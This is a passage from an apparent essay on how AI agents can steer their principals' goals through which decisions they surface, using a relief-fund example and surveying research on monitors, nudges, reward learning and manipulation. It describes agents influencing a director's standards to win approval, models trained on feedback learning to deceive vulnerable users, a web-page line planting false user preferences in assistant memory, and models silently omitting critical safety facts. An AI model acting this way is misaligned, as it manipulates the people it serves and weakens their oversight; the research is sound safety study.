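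This method may also lead the agent to the questions on which she is easiest to influence. The agent learns most from cases where different plausible goals would lead to different decisions, and these are likely to include cases she has not made up her mind about. Those undecided cases are like the middle of the price range in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, where almost anything could tip a decision. But the agent may also choose cases on which she has a firm view that it does not know about yet.

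The tests of GUIDE could not reveal any such influence, because Tiwari and colleagues used five simulated investors, played by a language model, whose hidden weights never changed. Their main measure was regret, the value an investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio when a better one is available. GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five, while that of two earlier systems fell from 0.678 to 0.560 and from 0.651 to 0.461. GUIDE's regret then rose to 0.081 after fifteen questions, apparently because some later questions made an already good estimate worse. So the method works well when there is a fixed goal to find. Tiwari and colleagues say future work should test it on people.

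With people, some of GUIDE's other features could matter as much as its choice of questions. GUIDE proposes new dimensions during the conversation and raises its confidence in a dimension when the investor confirms that she cares about it. An investor who had never thought about spreading her money across countries might start to care because GUIDE brought it up.

The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) goes further and tells people what to pay attention to. It learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee, and works out which aspects of the task its teacher neglected, such as the distance between the cup and a person. It then asks her to compare two movements that differ in that aspect, and tells her to focus on it. The calculation assumes that she ignores everything else. In a user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped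 the robot learn people's preferences.

At the fund, a similar message might read: "I am unsure how you treat missing papers. Please focus on the papers." This helps the director express her view on papers clearly if she already has one, but otherwise it may lead her to treat the family from the fire as a paperwork problem.

### Predicting what the principal will object to

A separate monitor can read the working agent's record and pick out decisions that the principal should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well language models do this in software engineering. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

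- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers delete a few requirements from the description of a task. The monitor has to find the places where the finished software depends on a choice that the description no longer covers.
- In *SilentSwap*, they change five behaviours of a program so that it no longer does what its description promises, though it still passes all its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
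- In *FeedbackTrace*, they use real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The monitor has to find a decision that the programmer later objected to.

FeedbackTrace is the most directly relevant to steering. Sun and colleagues looked for moments when a user corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement. They traced each objection back to an earlier decision and cut off the record just before the user spoke. A good monitor should flag that decision, identify what it affects, and point to the evidence. In one example, an agent's clean-up step may delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

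The eight models that Sun and colleagues tested as monitors did only moderately well. Two other language models scored how well each monitor's description matched the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of conversations. Sun and colleagues also developed a way of organizing the record into linked requests, actions and responses. This raised the range for finding evidence to 37 to 61 per cent, but the best average description score rose only to 0.52. For three of the models, the average rate of finding correct evidence in the unorganized record fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of conversations to 42 per cent in the longest third.

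This test is closer to the principal's concerns than a confidence threshold, because the right answers come from what users minded. But users can object only to what they notice. Suppose the relief fund's director is lenient, so that all 60 refusals of urgent families are mistakes by her standards, and that 16 of the 40 suspicious claims the agent paid were false. The bank tells her about all 16, but only four of the refused families reach her. She objects to these 20 decisions, 80 per cent of which involve fraud. A monitor that predicted her objections perfectly would therefore mostly show her fraud, even though refusals make up 60 of the 76 mistakes, or 79 per cent.

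Users' objections may also reflect goals they formed while watching the agent work. When a user revises a requirement in response to what the agent did, FeedbackTrace can treat the decision that prompted the revision as one the monitor should have flagged. Some of these users may have been like the practitioners who changed their criteria while grading a model's outputs. A monitor can then score well by predicting a wish that the agent's work helped produce. Reviewers had to confirm from the record before the objection that the decision was consequential, which gives some protection against this, but they did not have to establish that the user already held the view she later expressed.

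SpecGAP avoids the problem of unnoticed mistakes because its answers come from deleted requirements, not complaints. But the researchers could only delete requirements that somebody had written down, so the test does not cover goals that nobody had put into words.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant items that a system finds) without specifying which mattered more. The monitor detected the gap, the agent asked, and the user chose accuracy. Codex had not asked about this without the monitor. The question returned the decision to the user, who was responsible for it, though she may not have had a priority until she was asked.

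### Different pictures of the same pile

Each rule would fill the director's ten places differently. The table shows the average number of each kind that she would see.

| Surfacing rule | Routine | Urgent need, missing papers | Signs of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all applications | 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest confidence | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random draw from planned payments | 9.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
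| Highest information gain | 0 | 2 or 3, then it stops asking | 0 |
| Most likely objections | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the rules would select different files under most other assumptions too, because they use different criteria. A director who reads only suspicious files learns about a different part of the job than one who reads only urgent files.

Premise 4 is the stronger claim that no rule is neutral between goals. This includes even a random draw, because the director must first decide what to treat equally, such as applications or dollars requested. Suppose urgent families ask for $5,000 each and everyone else asks for $1,000. Urgent families then account for $300,000 of the $1,240,000 requested, so about 24 per cent of the draws would fall on them if she gives every dollar the same chance, compared with 6 per cent if she gives every application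 the same chance. She has a reason to draw by dollar if she thinks of the fund as a budget, and by application if she thinks of it as a queue of people, so her choice already reflects what she cares about.

So premise 4 is true in that no rule is even-handed by every standard, but the choice between two rules may still make little difference to her goals.

### Several agents in a row

In larger organizations, cases may pass through several agents before a person sees any. At Anthropic, for instance, a monitor flags transcripts, which then go through a second round of automated review before people read a few of them.

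Suppose a national charity receives 80,000 applications a month, in the same proportions as the relief fund, and has three layers of agents. If each layer passes 5 per cent of what it receives upward, 4,000 applications reach the second layer, 200 reach the third, and 10, or one in 8,000, reach the director.

Now suppose each layer passes up urgent families at half the usual rate, or 2.5 per cent. The 4,800 urgent applications shrink to 120, then 3, then 0.075. In general, if a kind of case makes up a share *s* of the pile, and each of *n* layers passes it up at *r* times the rate for other cases, its share of what the director sees is

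*s rⁿ / (s rⁿ + 1 − s)*.

With *s* = 0.06, *r* = 1/2 and *n* = 3, the share falls from 6 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. The director would see an urgent family about once every thirteen months, compared with about once every seven weeks under an even-handed selection. By the same arithmetic, if every layer passed suspicious applications upward at twice the usual rate, their share would rise from 4 to 25 per cent.

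An inspector who checked only the first layer would see the share of urgent families fall from 6 to about 3 per cent, and might think this acceptable. The effect becomes severe because the layers are biased in the same direction, which is likely if they run on the same model or follow the same instructions. With different models, the biases might partly cancel out. If one layer halves the rate for urgent families and the next doubles it, their share returns to its original level.

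The upper layers also depend on what the lower ones give them. In *LEASH*, the stronger agent takes over with the original instruction, the current screen and a record of the weaker agent's recent steps. So when an agent in the middle of a chain decides for an absent principal, another agent has helped shape how the choice is presented to it.

AI agents can be very sensitive to how options are presented to them. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses a basket of prizes and can spend points to see what the baskets contain.

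- *Defaults.* When the game offered one basket as the default, people chose it 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it practically every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as likely to choose it as people were.
- *Suggestions.* When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent.
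- *Highlighting.* When the game made it cheaper to look up one type of prize, people looked there first 81 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent. Three models did so more often than people, and most of the others less often. But when that prize was a poor one to look up, people were less likely to follow the cue than any of the models.

These models are now old. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, again concludes that the models respond to nudges far more than people do, for better and for worse. Some recent models with stronger reasoning were about as sensitive as people in certain set-ups, but not consistently, and only with much more computation. Good results can hide this sensitivity, as PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges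 than humans* points out, because a model that follows every cue scores well whenever the cue is right.

Agents may also take a principal's remarks too literally. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes shopping tests in which the agent reads a sentence about its user, for example that she is on a tight budget. MIT Media Lab reported that in tests of 17 agents, such preferences acted almost like hard rules. If the charity's director mentioned that she liked to see proper paperwork, an agent in the middle layer might stop forwarding the case of any family without it.

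The models in these studies chose baskets and products. Nobody tested whether one agent's summary changes which cases another agent passes to a person, but the results make that likely enough to be worth testing.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied an agent's rule for choosing which decisions to show and then measured its principal's goals. Such a study would give two groups of managers the same work and the same agent, but with a different rule for each group. After some weeks, both groups would judge the same new cases without the agent.

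Two related studies examine how AI persuades people about options they have already been shown. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) measured how 240 people ranked investments before and after talking to an AI that argued for a particular ranking. It varied the AI's style and how it framed its arguments, but not which decisions people saw. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared people's ratings of good and harmful options before and after conversations with agents that were sometimes manipulative.

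In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), agents chose one page from each pair of web pages for users who had already shown that they liked both. The resulting collections were slightly less distinctive than random selections from the users' own preferences, and the difference was smaller when the agent had information about the user. The users never had to use these collections, so the study cannot show whether their tastes would also have become more ordinary.

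## How an agent can steer goals without intending to

According to premise 5, an agent can steer its principal without anyone intending it to. Suppose the relief fund's agent sends the director the applications with the highest fraud scores, and after a year she has become strict about paperwork. Her strictness could be a side effect, a result the agent had an incentive to bring about, or one it intended.

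If the director becomes strict whether or not this helps the agent, the change is a side effect. The agent has an incentive to make her strict if that would improve its score, for example because its developers reward it for decisions she approves and strict directors approve more of them. It intends the change if it picks applications at least partly because they will make her strict.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines incentives precisely, using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over the director's goal only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's choice, through her goal, to the agent's score. A system that recommends articles and earns points for clicks can have such an incentive, because changing a user's opinions changes what she clicks. If the system instead earns points for the clicks that a model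 predicts from her original opinions, changing those opinions does not raise its score.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes testing whether an agent intends an outcome by checking whether it would still act if that outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

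Suppose the fund's director were certain to become strict whatever she read. If the agent would then do just as well by sending her a random sample of applications, it intended to make her strict. If it would still do better by sending the suspicious ones, her strictness was a side effect. An agent can also intend something purely as a means, as a robot that fetches coffee intends to operate the espresso machine. An agent that made the director strict to raise its approval score would therefore count as intending it. The test concerns only how the agent's choices would change, so it does not require software to have thoughts or feelings.

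Premise 5 holds even if the agent influences the director's goals only as a side effect. Incentives still matter, because they can push the director towards goals that suit the agent.

### A filter that never changes

Suppose a programmer wrote the fund's original surfacing rule as a fixed filter to stop fraud, with no view on how strict the director should be. The director judges her ten cases, and her weights shift a little. The next month the filter sends her the same kind of sample, whatever she now wants. It has no score that a change in her goal could improve, and it would select the same files even if she were certain to become strict regardless of what she saw. So nobody has an incentive or an intention to change her goal, but if premises 1 and 2 are true, it can still change.

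In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated a program that recommended articles to ten types of user, whose interest in a topic grew whenever they saw an article about it. Recommenders trained in the ordinary way could score better by making users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues removed this incentive by scoring some recommenders as if users' preferences had developed without the recommenders' influence. Those recommenders were about as accurate as the others and changed users' preferences less, but preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the program recommended articles at random.

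Because the researchers assumed that users come to like what they see, the simulation's result was nearly guaranteed and cannot show that people's goals drift. It does show that removing the incentive to change people is not enough if ordinary exposure changes them. Farquhar and colleagues call something stable if influencing it without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. A director's view of missing papers is probably less stable if nearly everything she knows about the subject comes from one agent.

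A side effect like this could just as easily work against the agent. If the filter sent hardship cases to the director, the director might become more lenient and start overturning the agent's refusals.

### Keeping the rule that draws the fewest corrections

Developers have to choose a rule for which decisions an agent shows its users. A natural way is to try several rules and keep the one whose users correct the agent least. This method can favour rules that influence users' goals, even if no rule has any aim of its own.

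Suppose the agent always refuses applications with missing papers. A lenient director approves 80 per cent of the agent's decisions she reviews and a strict one approves 95 per cent, regardless of which selection rule picked the decisions. All directors start lenient, and random selection keeps them lenient. In each month of fraud-heavy selection, a lenient director becomes strict with probability 0.3, and strict directors stay strict. A developer tries each selection rule at 100 funds for a year.

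| Month | Strict directors under fraud-heavy selection | Corrections under fraud-heavy selection | Corrections under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 15.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 12.4% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 12 | 98% | 5.3% | 20% |

The agent makes the same decisions under both rules. Over the year, directors correct about 9 per cent of them under the fraud-heavy rule and 20 per cent under the random one, because the fraud-heavy rule has changed the directors' goals. The developer takes the lower rate as a sign that the fraud-heavy rule works better and installs it everywhere.

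If the agent had instead paid every family with missing papers, lenient directors would have approved more of its decisions, and the same procedure would have favoured a rule that sent hardship cases to the directors. So this kind of selection tends to favour rules that lead principals to agree with whatever the agent already does.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simulation how selection can have this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues define an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn it given enough training, and pursued if the learner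 actually does it. Developers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns one point on the next step. Training counts only the present step, so the learner should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side. At intervals, they replaced the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner was still trained only on the reward from the current step, but those that happened to cooperate had collected the later rewards by the time the scores were compared. A developer who compares different rules for choosing which decisions to show after a year of use does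 something similar, because the results include later benefits that the rules were not designed to produce.

Shortening the trial does not reliably solve this. Cooperation appeared even when Krueger and colleagues replaced learners after every step. They suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the reward. Similarly, a developer might compare corrections made only in December at funds that have each used one rule all year. The developer would then credit the fraud-heavy rule for directors who became strict in the spring.

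In a simulated news service, the selected learners also changed their users' interests sooner and further, and their recommendations became accurate faster. This happened only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. As in the later simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the researchers built the change in users' interests into the environment.

Whether selection matters in practice depends on why principals correct their agents. If most corrections concern misread bank statements, selection will mainly affect how well developers' rules catch these errors. Selection will increase agents' influence on their principals only if rules differ in how they change people and those changes noticeably affect the number of corrections.

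Training a system directly on its users' reactions selects for behaviour that gets good reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The study is not evidence that choosing which decisions to show people changes their goals, because the users were simulated and the models won approval through what they wrote. But a rule for choosing which decisions to show, if it learned in the same way, might send one-sided samples only to the directors whose goals are easiest to change, and an inspector who checked only the average effect across directors could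 miss it.

### Answers that keep the question from coming back

Standing instructions can prevent a principal from revising a view that she might have changed after seeing a few more cases. Suppose the agent shows the director the first urgent application of the year, from the family whose home burned down, and she refuses it. The agent stores her answer as a standing instruction. If 60 urgent applications arrive each month, it refuses the other 719 that year without a reason to show her any of them, because the instruction already covers them.

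On the discovery view, storing an answer as a rule makes mistakes last. Suppose the director has a settled view about missing papers, and each of her answers has a four-in-five chance of reflecting it. If the agent acts on her first answer, it has a 20 per cent chance of following the wrong rule. If it waited for five answers and went with the majority, the chance would be about 6 per cent, assuming her mistakes were independent. On the construction view, there may be no mistake to correct, but the first case has more influence than it would if she had gone on to see others. People already tend to follow their own earlier answers, as the students did when they treated one price as a precedent for later ones, and an agent that stores those answers follows them on the person's behalf.

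An agent might store a director's answer about one kind of application, perhaps only to save her time, and stop bringing her such applications. This is steering if she would have ended the year with a different goal had the agent kept bringing them to her.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce that stores its principal's answers in this way. The agent spent ten days reproducing a published result about training AI models, while its principal checked in once a day. A clock woke the agent at intervals to read its files, decide what to do, act and update the files. It kept her answers as "standing decisions" and read them every time it woke, so that it could carry on in her absence.

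The agent woke 211 times, and its working context was reset 47 times. The records list 25 escalations and nine decisions that only the principal could make. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and software that shortens a long record to make room can silently delete a restriction the principal imposed. Storing her answers in files protected them from this, but rereading an answer keeps it in force without checking whether she would still give it.

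An agent can also apply a stored answer to questions the principal never had in mind. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about subjects such as health, money and law, varying the notes about the user in the models' memory but keeping the questions the same. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own values, such as whether a family with two young children should fly to Edinburgh or take the train. The table shows how often each model picked an option for the user without laying out the trade-off.

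| Model | Stored preference for short, simple answers | Preference planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

With neutral notes, the models did this in only 0 to 3 per cent of answers. In the planted condition, the user asked for a summary of a news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. DeepSeek and Gemini saved a note every time saying that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, though the user had said nothing of the kind, while Haiku never saved such a note.

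The stored preference is better evidence for premise 5 than the planted one, because whoever adds a line to a web page to change an assistant's behaviour intends that change, even if the assistant does not. Someone who asks for short answers wants to read less, and may not realise that she is also letting the assistant choose between cost, time and carbon emissions. She then never has to weigh them, so she has no reason to learn about them or form a view.

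The notes also led models to leave out facts. With a stored preference for short answers, the share of Gemini's answers that omitted something critical rose from 16 to 64 per cent, and the other models' shares rose to between 12 and 27 per cent. In 78 to 96 per cent of these answers, the model did not tell the user that anything was missing. In one case with the planted preference, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. Gemini suggested an eave or awning and did not mention carbon monoxide.

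Some of these omissions are avoidable. When Cahyono told the models not to leave out information that could change a decision, and to admit when they had shortened an answer, silent omissions fell to between 2 and 8 per cent, but the models still left out much of the missing information. Four of the five models restored more of it when they had to list the essential points before seeing the notes about the user.

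Each percentage in the table is based on 40 answers, graded by two other language models. Cahyono didn't test how people respond to the assistants' answers, so the study shows how an answer can obscure a trade-off but doesn't measure what the user would want after reading it.

### Gaining approval over several months

A more capable agent might plan ahead and find that it does better in later months if it first changes what its principal wants. In 2020, researchers studied a closely related problem, in which agents learn a goal from people while already acting on it.

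*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who wants the most points asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, meaning that the learner's own actions affect which goal it can expect to end up with.

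The learner can also rig the result by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew it. As long as it asked neither, its goal remained half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by that mixed goal but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Similarly, if refusals were easier for the fund's agent to get right than payments, it could ask the director about a forged bank statement and avoid asking about the fire.

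Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy in which the agent aims for whatever it would have learned under a fixed default, such as always asking the mother. But they add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

The parents in this example never change their minds. Only the learner's conclusion depends on whom it asks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a model in which the person's own goal can change. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. In the standard version, the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed function *R(s, a, s′)* gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes her preferences and beliefs.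 The reward becomes *R_θ(s, a, s′)*, and the agent's action can change *θ* as well as *s*:

*P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*.

In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, two versions of the same person can disagree about which action is best, and the mathematics does not determine which version is right.

The relief fund shows how influence can pay. As before, a lenient director approves 80 per cent of the agent's decisions and a strict one 95 per cent, and a month of fraud-heavy selection makes a lenient director strict with probability 0.3. She gives her approval for the month before any change takes effect. If the agent counts only one month, it expects 0.80 under either rule and gains nothing by influencing her. Over two months, its expected approval with fraud-heavy selection is

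*0.80 + (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 1.645*,

compared with *0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60* for random selection. An agent that maximizes approval over two months therefore picks the fraud-heavy sample. Nobody has told it to make the director strict. Its developers asked only for decisions that she would approve of.

By Ward and colleagues' test, this agent intends the director to become strict, because if she were guaranteed to become strict anyway, a random sample of files would work just as well. Premise 5 then holds for the people involved but not for the agent. If the agent had learned the same habit from past scores without representing the director's goal at all, its intention would be harder to identify, but she would see the same files.

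### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent's optimization horizon is the period over which it adds up its rewards. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon affects influence.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If the director would change her mind only after three months of suspicious files, an agent that trains on one month at a time cannot learn that the files have this effect.

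A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile when it lowers the agent's reward at first. Suppose the fraud-heavy sample irritates the director, so her approval rate is 6 percentage points lower in the first month. Over two months, the agent's total reward is 1.585, and it would do better with a random sample. Over three months, it gets about 2.46 with the fraud-heavy sample, compared with 2.40 with a random one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for the simple case where a person can move from one goal to another but not back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any achievable without the change, causing it is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon.

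But a longer horizon can discourage influence, because the agent counts damage that appears later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but gradually makes users trust the service less, so a recommender that counts only today's clicks will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. If the director would stop trusting the agent after a newspaper reported on the refused families, an agent with a one-year horizon might avoid the fraud-heavy sample that an agent with a three-month horizon would choose.

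Since no planning horizon removes every incentive for an AI to influence a person's goals, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of serving someone whose goals change. The table restates them for the director.

| What the agent tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Her goal at each moment | It pays to give her goals that are easier to satisfy |
| Her goal at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
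| Her goal at the start | The agent may hold her to her first view and ignore what she learns |
| The goals she would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help her to better goals than those, and may still influence her |
| Her goal at each moment, provided the agent leaves her goals as they would have been without it | The agent may be able to do little or nothing |
| Her present goal, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, and the agent plans less well |
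| One goal that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which goal is correct |
| Every goal she might come to have, so that by each of them she is at least as well off as with no agent | Often only an agent that does nothing would qualify |

All eight either allow influence that seems undesirable or make the agent too cautious to be useful. Under the third, the agent gains nothing from changing the director's approval standards, because it serves only the director as she was in January, but the same rule can hold a person to a goal he would regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served only his initial goal would push him into poetry and keep him there.

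They compare the standard method of training language models on people's ratings to the second notion in the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model might then learn to win the rater over with flattery or an authoritative tone.

These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every goal the person could have and how each action would change her. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even when the agent has nothing to learn. Their definition of influence resembles steering, except that they always compare an agent with one that does nothing. What doing nothing would mean at the fund is unclear, because someone has to choose the ten applications.

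### Would a short horizon solve the problem?

The calculation for the director suggests a remedy. If the agent gains nothing over one month, its developers could train it to optimize over one month only. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to do this without making an agent useless at long tasks. Developers train the agent only on the reward for its immediate action, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, not from the agent's own search for strategies that work in the long run. The agent gets no extra reward for a strategy whose benefits the overseer does not recognize, so it has no reason to learn one.

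This is a good answer to planned influence, because the agent would no longer send the director suspicious files in January to gain her approval in February. However, it could still learn to influence her in ways that are rewarded immediately. If a director judges a family more harshly just after reading three forgeries, an agent can show her the forgeries first and get its refusal approved within minutes, even with a one-month horizon. The overseer also has goals. If the overseer is the director herself, and her earlier cases have made her strict, she will estimate the value of each action by her strict standards, and the agent will learn to meet them.

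A short horizon does not keep a fixed filter from steering goals, because the filter has no horizon to shorten. It also does not stop developers from selecting for influence, because they can compare rules on a year's corrections even if each rule was trained to look only one month ahead. Krueger and colleagues' learners were short-sighted in this way.

For standing instructions, a short horizon can even make things worse. In the earlier example, the agent has seen the director refuse two urgent families and is 99.7 per cent sure that she is strict. Suppose that a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 4 units, and asking her a question that would settle the matter counts as a loss of 1. If she is in fact lenient, the agent wrongly refuses 60 families a month, so given its remaining doubt, the expected loss from not asking is about 0.7 units a month. An agent that counts only this month will not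 ask her again. Over a year, the expected loss is about 9 units, so an agent that looked that far ahead would ask.

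## When shaping a principal's goals is objectionable

An agent that changes what its principal wants has not necessarily wronged her. Teachers and colleagues change people's goals all the time, and a director who had never changed her mind in twenty years of relief work would probably be worse at her job. Philosophers mostly use the concept of manipulation to judge when such influence is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This description covers steering as well as influence on a single choice. But philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their accounts differ on whether software that has no wish to influence anyone can manipulate.

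Four cases help to compare the accounts.

- *The teacher.* A teacher trains new grants officers. She starts with obvious frauds and obvious hardship and brings in mixed cases later, so that her students learn to weigh need against honesty. She doesn't announce this plan but would explain it to anyone who asked.
- *The chief of staff.* A minister has cut a housing benefit. His chief of staff removes letters from families who lost their homes, because they upset the minister and make him reopen settled decisions. After a year, the minister cares less about hardship than he would have if he had read them.
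- *The unsure agent.* The relief fund's agent shows the director the eight applications it is least sure about, all of which show signs of fraud, and two that it draws at random from the rest. It aims only to avoid mistakes. The director becomes strict about paperwork.
- *The shuffled queue.* The fund's software puts the director's ten applications in random order. One month, three forgeries happen to come just before the family from the fire. She refuses the family and stays stricter from then on.

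In each case, someone ends up with a different goal than they would have had under another arrangement. Most people would accept what the teacher does and condemn what the chief of staff does, so a good account of manipulation should at least distinguish between the two.

### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Elsewhere they explain that an influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The idea is that someone who doesn't notice an influence can't weigh it up and resist it, so she loses some control over her own decision.

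On this account, the chief of staff's conduct is objectionable because the minister cannot ask about letters he has never heard of. The teacher's conduct is acceptable because her students could easily find out how she ordered the examples. Refusing to tell them might count against her, even if they learned just as much.

The unsure agent is harder to classify. Even if the director knows how it picks her ten files, she can't easily find out how they affect her, because she would need to compare herself with a copy who had read something else. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty. A person may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. The shuffled queue also affects the director without her noticing,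 so if hidden influence were enough for manipulation, a random number generator could manipulate people. Requiring that someone target a weakness rules this out, but it also means that the unsure agent does not manipulate the director, since it targets nothing.

Some later definitions of manipulation depend on whether the aim is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. The unsure agent isn't manipulative by this definition either, as long as its real objective is to avoid mistakes. It might be if its developers had trained it to win her approval and told her only that it avoids mistakes.

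Manipulation also doesn't seem to require secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, and still call them manipulative. If the director refused an application, an agent could bring it back every morning until she gave in, and she would know what it was trying to get her to do.

### The influencer's own ideals

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person should not give too much attention to things that matter little to the choice. For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the influencer's own. Iago manipulates Othello because he tries to make him feel a jealousy that Iago knows has no basis. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential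 account of manipulation but rejects it.

The teacher isn't manipulating her students, because she is trying to bring them closer to what she considers good judgment. That would be true even if her judgment were poor. If she sincerely believed that someone's need never excuses a missing document, she could arrange the examples to make her students equally harsh, and on Noggle's account she still wouldn't be manipulating them.

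On this account, if the chief of staff thinks a minister ought to take account of such families, he is manipulating the minister by withholding the letters, but not if he honestly thinks they are a distraction. Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the influenced person's state of mind is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer believes. The chief of staff would then be manipulating the minister in both cases, provided the letters really are relevant.

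The unsure agent and the shuffled queue hold no ideals for the director and are not trying to make her fall short of any. An account that depends on what the influencer believes therefore barely applies to such software, though it could apply to the developers. Noggle's more recent theory defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This might suit the unsure agent better if the director comes to believe, mistakenly, that 80 per cent of applicants are suspect. But if she knows the true figure and has only become stricter, it is less clear that she has made a mistake. She may be wrong about her own goal on the discovery view, but on the construction view she may have had no earlier goal on this point to be wrong about.

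### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, offers an account of manipulation designed partly for software. Influence is manipulative, on this account, if it aims at a goal and its method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the person being influenced. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but people took him to mean that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. He meant that manipulators don't care whether their method helps the other person see good reasons.

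Klenk borrows one example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that such arguments win elections. She would switch to another method if it worked better. Klenk counts this as manipulation, even though she tells no lies and hides nothing about the policy.

The account easily distinguishes the teacher from the chief of staff. The teacher orders her examples to help students see why need sometimes outweighs a missing document, whereas the chief of staff removes letters that contain reasons because those reasons get in the way.

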